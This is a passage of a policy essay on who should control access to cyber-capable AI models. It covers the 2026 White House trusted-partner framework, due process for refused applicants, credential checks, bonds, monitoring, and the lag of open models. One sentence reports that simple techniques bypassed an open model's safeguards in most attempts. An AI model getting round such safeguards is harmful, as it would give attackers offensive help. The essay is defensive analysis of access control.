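A gatekeeper could accept proof that outsiders already have. A maintainer, for example, can show with almost no effort that they control a widely used project. But Jia Tan could have shown the same for XZ Utils, so this proof is better suited to access that covers only the project's own code.

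### Lobbying for a place

Selection by invitation creates a different problem, which is that organisations lobby to be invited. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview. By then, more than 200 companies and governments had it. Security vendors were especially keen because competitors with access might use it to find flaws and build products that vendors without access couldn't match.

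Lobbying gives the company some useful information, since an organisation that argues hard for access probably has a use for it. But it also favours organisations with money and contacts, including the company's existing customers. Axios notes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI restrict dangerous capabilities while making money from them. This doesn't show that either company sold places to its best customers, but outsiders have no easy way to check.

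### The White House list

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the US government a new model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order also tells officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. Such organisations might need access badly but lack the contacts to lobby for it.

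The framework was voluntary, but developers had reason to take the government's requests seriously. That month the administration blocked Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline, and got permission to restore them after weeks of negotiation.

US officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview on 26 June went to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

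The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback. OpenAI's executives couldn't explain how the White House decided, so a company that didn't get approval would have had trouble finding out why.

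OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), so companies outside the preview waited only 13 days longer than those in it. Exclusion does more damage when a model is never released to the public.

A week later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that future partner programmes would need explicit government approval for each participant. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Altman's account suggests that, at least for GPT-5.6, the government's opinion decided who got access.

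*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration finished its AI review framework on 1 August but showed it only to selected companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy favours the biggest developers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) had earlier reported that the framework would exempt some open models. That might spare small developers a review, but they can't plan for the exemption without seeing its terms.

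The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner membership that month as possibly one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America. The rules remained unclear. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the government for having no public criteria for trusted partners. On 1 November, Reed's *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (2026) reported that the White House cyber office, in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, had refused to release any of its 30 records (60 pages) on the framework.

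Anthropic published its own entry requirements in October and said it reviews applications jointly with the government only for its highest tier. The government therefore seems to have less of a role in lower-tier decisions than CNBC's sources had predicted, at least at Anthropic.

### Who should decide

Companies know their products and can decide quickly. Anthropic, for example, went from about 50 partners to more than 200 in two months. A company also sees how approved users behave and can withdraw access when something looks wrong, without waiting for a regulator. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, accept that developers can sort their own models into risk tiers quickly, but object that no independent party verifies the result. The same objection applies when a company chooses its users, especially if it profits more from some applicants than from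 others.

Vivek Chilukuri, a security researcher at the think tank CNAS (2026), objects to leaving decisions about something like a cyber weapon to "the judgment and goodwill of a few companies". A government may know from intelligence that a respectable-looking firm is a front for a foreign state, which a company registry wouldn't reveal. The FBI already searches classified files when it vets scientists who work with dangerous pathogens. Officials also answer to voters, legislators and courts, at least in principle. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants Congress to make the order's testing and early government access mandatory.

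The White House list is a poor test of government licensing, because the order rules out a mandatory licence and gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. The government gained influence over access without the procedures that normally come with a licence. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can review.

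Hickok also warns that the administration can pick winners and losers, and cites a social media post in which the defence secretary said his department had kicked Anthropic out of its building. Officials might favour applicants for political reasons, just as a company might favour its customers. Foreign users have even less influence. In September the White House wanted to review new American models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

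An independent body could apply one standard across companies and hear appeals without defending its own earlier decision. Toh and Jain prefer this arrangement, in which national AI safety institutes or an international standards body would publish the criteria and the evidence each tier requires. An applicant refused by one company for a missing document would then have a fair idea of what the next company would ask for. But if the common standard is wrong, it shuts the same people out everywhere. An outside body also sees less of what users do with a model, and may take longer to adapt to a new model.

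The Federation of American Scientists proposes a more limited change. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would publish criteria for trusted partners. Separately, federally funded research centres would assess the models, because the director of the National Security Agency now both sets the threshold for a powerful model and decides which models meet it. The centres depend on the government for money, not on AI companies, so they would be better at catching a developer's mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

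The remaining option is to have few gates. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI argued the government's process for GPT-5.6 shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them. Wide access lets a maintainer fix a flaw without first persuading a company or an official that they deserve the tool, and it gives less power to whoever would otherwise control access. Toh and Jain oppose open release of the most capable models, but they still credit open models with making independent auditing easier, reducing dependence on a few providers and serving neglected languages better.

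Foreign competition strengthens the argument. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6 in general performance, according to CNBC. If attackers can soon download a comparable model, a gate gives defenders only a short head start, and shutting out honest defenders wastes some of it.

Wide access is easier to justify in cybersecurity than in biology. Defenders can often fix a software flaw within days and distribute the fix to millions of computers. A vaccine takes months even if CEPI meets its target, and people have to receive it one at a time. Nobody can take back an openly released model, either, if the optimists turn out to be wrong.

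Much of the dispute over who should control access concerns different parts of the job, which includes writing the criteria, judging each application and hearing appeals. Companies are well placed to judge ordinary applications quickly, but not to hear appeals against their own decisions. Governments can contribute intelligence about particular applicants without choosing every customer, and an independent body could write the criteria and handle appeals. Hard cases would remain, such as an applicant that the company trusts but an intelligence agency doesn't.

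### What due process would need

A fair procedure would give a refused applicant four things:

1. **Published reasons.** The gatekeeper publishes its criteria and tells each refused applicant which one they failed. It can keep back details that would help a forger or expose an intelligence source. "We could not confirm your employer" is enough for an honest applicant to act on.
2. **An appeal.** Someone who didn't make the first decision looks at the case again and can overturn it.
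3. **A time limit.** If the deadline passes, the case should go to a more senior reviewer. Automatic approval would reward applicants who send confusing paperwork.
4. **An outside audit.** An independent reviewer checks a random sample of refusals. If 30 out of 200 sampled applicants had met the criteria, about 15 per cent of refusals were mistakes, give or take 5 percentage points. The reviewer could also compare small firms with large ones, or applicants from different countries.

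The audit would miss people who never applied because they expected to fail. It would also do little good if outsiders couldn't see the results. AI companies signed a safety accord with the White House on 29 September, but it carries no penalties and doesn't require them to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

Existing schemes offer some of these protections.

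| Scheme | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Published requirements, target review times for two of three tiers, a new application after seven days | Red Team reviews are running late, and applying again is not an appeal |
| OpenAI's trusted access | Published factors, another attempt in some cases | Support staff can't explain or overturn a failed check |
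| White House trusted partners | A 30-day limit on the government's early access to a model | No public criteria as of October, and no deadline in the order for deciding on a partner |
| US security clearances | Published guidelines, written reasons, an appeal, audits by GAO | The standard measure of speed leaves out the slowest tenth of cases |

The security clearance system is the most useful comparison because it also has to protect secrets. Under Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, someone who is refused a clearance gets as detailed a written explanation as national security allows, and can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold one of these steps in a particular case only by personally certifying that it would damage national security. Hickok accepts that a classified test for AI models stops adversaries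 from learning which attacks the government can detect. That is a good reason to keep the test secret, but it doesn't explain why a hospital or a small security firm can't know the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

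## What makes a gate harder to game?

A gate can admit the wrong person because the evidence is forged, borrowed, or true but uninformative. The table lists ten measures that can help. The entries are judgements and assume that the gatekeeper applies each measure properly.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a credential with its issuer | Forged | A short delay, and refusals for people whose issuer keeps poor records |
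| Live identity checks and hardware keys | Borrowed, unless the owner helps | Equipment, lost privacy and locked-out users |
| Vouching with a penalty for the voucher | All three, if the voucher knows the applicant well | Exclusion of people without an institution |
| Bonds or insurance | True but uninformative | Money that poorer applicants don't have |
| Access limited to one project or system | None at entry, but it limits the damage from all three | A new approval for each job |
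| Monitoring of use | Borrowed, and true but uninformative | Confidentiality and false alarms |
| Fast revocation | None at entry, but it shortens the damage from all three | Honest users cut off by mistake |
| Shared exclusion lists | True but uninformative, for known offenders only | One company's mistake follows the person to the others |
| Random audits | Forged evidence and broken promises | Staff time on both sides |
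| Regular covert tests | None directly, but they reveal which failures the gate misses | Staff time and careful authorisation |

### Confirming documents and people

Confirming a credential with its issuer gives the most protection for the least trouble. In GAO's last test of radioactive-materials sales, this check exposed a counterfeit licence. The gatekeeper has to look up the issuer's contact details itself, because a forger can print a friend's phone number on the document. It also has to ask whether the credential is still valid, since a revoked licence looks the same on paper.

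There is less evidence for live identity checks. The clearest example is the video call that exposed an impostor using John Kurrle's name. A hardware key can tie later logins to whoever passed the check, but neither measure stops an owner from lending their account.

A gatekeeper can also make stolen access expire. Anthropic requires organisations in Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days. Under this rule, the criminals who used one company's stolen key for about three weeks would have had to steal a new one at least twice. Anthropic recommends that organisations stop storing keys and instead have each program prove its identity through the organisation's own login system and receive a pass that soon expires. A large firm will hardly notice the engineering time this takes to set up, but a lone researcher might.

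### Giving someone else something to lose

A university can judge its own researchers better than an AI company can, but it has little reason to be strict unless it faces a penalty for mistakes. Feldman and colleagues propose a scheme for biological AI tools that would create such a penalty by putting the whole institution's access at risk. Suppose that losing access would cost a university $2 million, and that one researcher's access is worth $10,000. The university should then vouch for the researcher only if it thinks the chance of losing its access because of them is below 0.5 per cent ($10,000 ÷ $2 million). Feldman and colleagues point out that a refusal to sponsor someone is informative too.

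The penalty could backfire. The university may refuse to sponsor honest people it hardly knows, such as independent researchers. A laboratory head who discovers misuse also has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it could lead to the $2 million penalty. Institutions that report a problem themselves should therefore face a much smaller penalty.

With a bond, applicants put up their own money and lose it if the gatekeeper finds misuse. If the chance of discovery is *q*, a bond of *D* deters someone who would gain *B* only when:

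*qD* > *B*

If the gatekeeper discovers half of all misuse, a bond must exceed $60,000 to deter the opportunist in the earlier examples, for whom access is worth $30,000. Borrowing that much at 8 per cent costs $4,800 a year. The honest professional can afford this, but it would use up nearly all of the $5,000 that access is worth to the unpaid maintainer. Deterring the state-backed team would take a bond of more than $10 million, which would drive away almost everyone else. Somebody other than the AI company should hold the money and decide on forfeits, because a company that kept forfeited bonds would profit from finding misuse.

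Insurance is better suited to discouraging carelessness than deliberate misuse. An insurer that has to pay when criminals misuse a client's account will want to know how the client protects it, and may charge less for good security. But insurers generally don't cover a policyholder's own deliberate crimes, and they have too few past claims to price rare catastrophes reliably.

### Narrowing access and withdrawing it

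A penetration tester with permission to attack one client's network needs the model's help only on that network. Companies can enforce some limits like this technically. Applicants who reach Anthropic's models through a cloud provider have to link the cloud account where they use the model and complete a setup step that shows they administer it, though this doesn't show that they have permission to attack anything.

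A gatekeeper could apply the same idea to targets. The owner of a system would place a one-time code on it, and the model would help attack only systems that carry one. The gatekeeper could then check permission for each job instead of relying on a promise from months earlier. Owners would have a little more work before each test, and an intruder who already controlled a system could place the code too. Narrow access can also have wide effects, as Jia Tan's control of one small compression project did.

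Fast revocation helps most when harm builds up over time. If a thief copies 1,000 records a day, ending access after one day instead of ten prevents the theft of 9,000 records. Ending access does not remove a dangerous design that the user has already saved.

A user removed by one company can also apply to another. Feldman and colleagues add that a company may hesitate to ban a customer who can move to a competitor. They propose a shared exclusion list, modelled on the way banks exchange information. US law lets registered financial institutions tell each other about suspected money laundering. More than 7,200 have registered, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity. Only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million reports FinCEN received that year, or 1.4 per cent, mentioned such an exchange. Some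 exchanges may go unmentioned, but the figure suggests that institutions don't routinely share information even when the law allows it.

### Testing the gate itself

Random audits would show how often firms keep the promises that Anthropic takes on trust, such as a promise to run background checks on testers. If Anthropic audited 50 of 1,000 firms and found that 10 had skipped the checks, the share of all 1,000 that had skipped them would probably be between 10 and 34 per cent. Audits can focus on riskier firms, as in the square-root rule for airport searches, but every firm needs some chance of being audited.

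Covert tests measure false acceptances, which can't be identified from ordinary records. A company that sends itself 60 fake applications and approves 3 has an estimated false acceptance rate of 5 per cent for applicants of that kind, with a plausible range of 1 to 14 per cent. A test of that size can expose a bad gate, but confirming that a gate is very good would take more applications.

In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe covert tests they ran on a much larger scale. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries to see whether the firms would ask for identity documents, as international rules require.

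In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) then tested the banks. They formed shell companies and asked all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others had nothing suspicious about them. Under international rules, banks should look harder at riskier customers, but these banks barely distinguished between the two kinds of company, if at all, in how often they offered their services or how well they identified the owners. They paid just as little attention to how much money the company offered to bring, which may mean that staff were following a routine. The experiment doesn't show how many accounts the riskier companies would have opened, because a bank that answers an email can still refuse the customer later.

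AI companies could copy this design by submitting pairs of applications that differ in one warning sign, such as a client reference that nobody can confirm. If reviewers approve both versions equally often, the sign isn't affecting their decisions.

### What banks' checks have achieved

Proposals for know-your-customer checks on AI users often cite banking as a model. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026), an International Monetary Fund lawyer's review of a book by the journalist Oliver Bullough, describes heavy investment in anti-money-laundering systems and limited results. Estimates of laundering have stayed at roughly 2 to 5 per cent of world GDP.

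Authorities recover very little of this money. UN News (2011) reported a United Nations estimate that they seize and freeze much less than 1 per cent of illicit flows, and OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, put it at about 0.2 per cent. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) found that the policy affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the amounts behind Pol's estimate: authorities intercept about $3 billion of some $3 trillion a year, and compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion.

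European estimates are higher but still low. Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* reports that EU justice ministers discussed the problem in January 2026. Agence Europe has also quoted an EU report that put seizures at 2.2 to 4.4 per cent of organised crime's revenue but warned that no fully reliable data exist.

Defenders can reply that the recovery rate measures only part of the rules' effect. A criminal who gives up a scheme because no bank will take the proceeds leaves nothing to seize. The rules may also make laundering more expensive. If launderers charge an extra 5 per cent because of the rules, criminals lose fifty times as much to the increase as they would to seizures at a rate of 0.1 per cent. The size of these effects is uncertain because researchers cannot observe a comparable world without the rules. The rules also displace some crime instead of preventing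 it. El Khoury notes that laundering often bypasses banks through trade and informal networks, which the rules hardly reach.

The evidence that financial records help investigators is better. The IRS (2026) reported that the main suspect in almost 89 per cent of its criminal investigations in the 2025 fiscal year appeared in at least one filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law in this area. But only 11.7 per cent of the investigations began with a filing. FinCEN reports that the FBI arrested 5,957 people with some link to these filings, though a link doesn't mean the filing led to the arrest.

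In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthony (2026) sees this as a failure. Anthony estimates that the year's 28.7 million filings started only about 275 IRS investigations, while financial institutions spend $59 billion a year on compliance. The estimate should be about 308, because 275 covers only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. It also leaves out investigations by other agencies. Even so, the yield is low for 4.8 million suspicious activity reports.

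Anthony argues that if the filings mostly help after the police already suspect someone, the police could get a warrant for the records instead. This is a good argument against mass reporting but a weaker one against identity checks, because a warrant for an account is of little use if the bank never established who owned it. For AI companies, the comparison favours verified identities and searchable records over a duty to report every odd prompt. A duty to report also encourages over-reporting, because a bank risks a large fine for missing a suspicious customer (FinCEN's penalties came to over $1.3 billion that year) but has less to fear from reporting a harmless one.

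### When two layers fail together

Most gates combine an entry check with monitoring afterwards, as security clearances do with continuous vetting. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 20 of them are malicious. The entry check passes 20 per cent of the malicious applicants and refuses 5 per cent of the honest ones. Monitoring then misses 25 per cent of the malicious users who got in and flags 1 per cent of the honest users.

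| Stage | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 20 | 99,980 |
| Pass the entry check | 4 | 94,981 |
| Get flagged by monitoring | 3 | 950 |
| Keep access without a flag | 1 | 94,031 |

If the two layers fail independently, a malicious applicant's chance of getting past both is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 per cent, so one of the 20 succeeds on average. The company also refuses 4,999 honest people at entry and wrongly flags 950 later. Only about 1 in 318 flagged users is malicious, so someone should review a flag before the company permanently withdraws access.

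Now suppose that one of the 20 has stolen the identity of a respected security researcher. The entry check passes this applicant because the researcher's record is real. The monitoring software compares each user's activity with their stated work, and a security researcher is supposed to write attack code, so it finds nothing unusual. This attacker is certain to beat both layers, and the other 19 still have a 5 per cent chance each:

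1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

One stolen identity has almost doubled the expected number of successful attackers. If four of the 20 attackers had stolen identities, the expected number would be 4.8. The company might not discover the problem by testing each layer separately, because ordinary fake applicants would still produce error rates of 20 and 25 per cent. It would need an authorised tester to try to pass both layers using the same real person's identity, with that person's consent.

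A third layer that misses 25 per cent of attackers would reduce the figure from 1.95 to about 0.49 if it worked equally well against the stolen identity. The code on the target system might do this, since a stolen name doesn't give an attacker control of a client's network. If the third layer also relied on the researcher's identity, the figure would be about 1.24. The company should therefore choose new layers that rarely fail and that fail in different ways from the existing ones.

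Feldman and colleagues overstate the independence of their scheme's tiers when they write that each "contributes independent security value". The second and third tiers both check a user's activity against the stated purpose, which the institution endorsed in the first. An applicant who deceives the institution about that purpose therefore weakens all three.

### Monitoring and confidential work

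Many legitimate users have good reasons to keep their prompts secret. A security firm's prompts may describe flaws that its client hasn't fixed, and a drug company's may contain unpatented designs. A store of such prompts would be very valuable to a thief, so monitoring can create a new risk while reducing another.

Organisations exempt from Anthropic's data-retention rule can use its cyber programme for internal work with no retention. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so the programme accepts only exempt organisations there. These organisations may well deserve the trust, but if one misuses its access, investigators will have much less data to examine.

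Short retention causes a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, which may be too short to reveal the slow patterns that Feldman and colleagues want to detect. A company could delete the text on schedule but keep a weekly count of each account's flagged requests.

Anthropic is also preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. An organisation that holds its own records might be able to alter them. To detect this, the AI company could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the text. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the text, but an investigator who later obtains the record can use it to confirm that the record is the original. The fingerprint can't restore a record the organisation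 has deleted.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

Identity checks can also put honest people at risk. A researcher who studies a government's spyware may not want their name in a company's files. Privacy-preserving credentials let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest. An issuer such as a university checks the person and signs a digital statement of their details. The person's device then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets the AI company verify that the signed statement contains the required fact without seeing the statement.

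This kind of proof can establish that a recognised university employs the applicant and that the credential hasn't expired. It can also limit each credential to one account. The device combines a secret in the credential with the AI company's name to produce a pseudonym that is always the same at that company but different at every other company. If the university issues only one credential per person, a banned user can't come back under a new pseudonym.

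The proof can't establish that the university was right about the applicant, that the applicant means well, or that the person at the keyboard owns the credential. Lending a credential may even become easier, because the company can't compare a user's face with a name it doesn't know. Storing the secret in a phone that unlocks only for its owner makes theft harder but doesn't stop the owner from lending the credential.

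Separate pseudonyms also interfere with shared exclusion lists, since no company can recognise a user whom another has banned. A common pseudonym would fix this, but it would also let companies combine their records of what each person does. Cryptographers have designed a better alternative, in which applicants prove that they aren't on the list without revealing who they are. After a serious incident, however, investigators need to know who the user was. A third party could hold each user's name in encrypted form and release it only under a court order, but this would make the third party a target for hackers and governments.

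These credentials therefore suit lower tiers, where the gatekeeper mainly needs to confirm that someone belongs to a real institution and has only one account. At the highest tiers, the deterrent effect of knowing a user's name is probably worth more than the user's privacy.

### How much time a gate buys

All these measures lose much of their value once people who fail the checks can get the same capability elsewhere. For AI, the main alternative is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the best open one and comparing their release dates.

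| Estimate | How far open models trail in cyber ability |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI), most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Broadly unchanged since July |

The first two estimates come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the best possible performance from them, so the real gap may have been a little shorter. Epoch's estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and is based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

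The newest result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). On three simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so a gate around Mythos 5 kept that level of ability from the public for about five months.

After that, restrictions on the closed model do little to stop attackers. In an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI also met little resistance from the open models it tested in July. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long simulated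 attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Several months of restricted access can be very useful to defenders if they get their fixes to users in time. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore went too far in concluding in June that open models were overtaking the argument about restricting Mythos. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows how users can be exposed when fixes reach them late. Mozilla publishes some fixes for Firefox before it ships them to users, and GLM-5.3 used these fixes to work out how to attack six recent releases. One such attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

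The table shows how much the delay in shipping matters, assuming that defenders find flaws at a steady rate from the day they get the restricted model until an open model matches it.

| Time from finding a flaw to protecting users | Share fixed in time with a 4-month gap | Share fixed in time with a 7-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% | 86% |
| 3 months | 25% | 57% |

If the gap is four months and each fix takes three months to ship, defenders would gain more from shipping each fix two months faster than from a gate that lasted three months longer. AI companies that restrict a model to help defenders therefore have a reason to help small software projects write, test and distribute fixes.

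The companies should also review each gate when an open model catches up, because the gate then prevents less harm while honest applicants still face the same paperwork. Strict checks may still make sense for the newest models, since open ones remain months behind. AISI's figures cover only cyber ability, and many specialised biology tools are already open. A gate on radioactive material such as caesium can stay useful much longer, because the material can't be downloaded.
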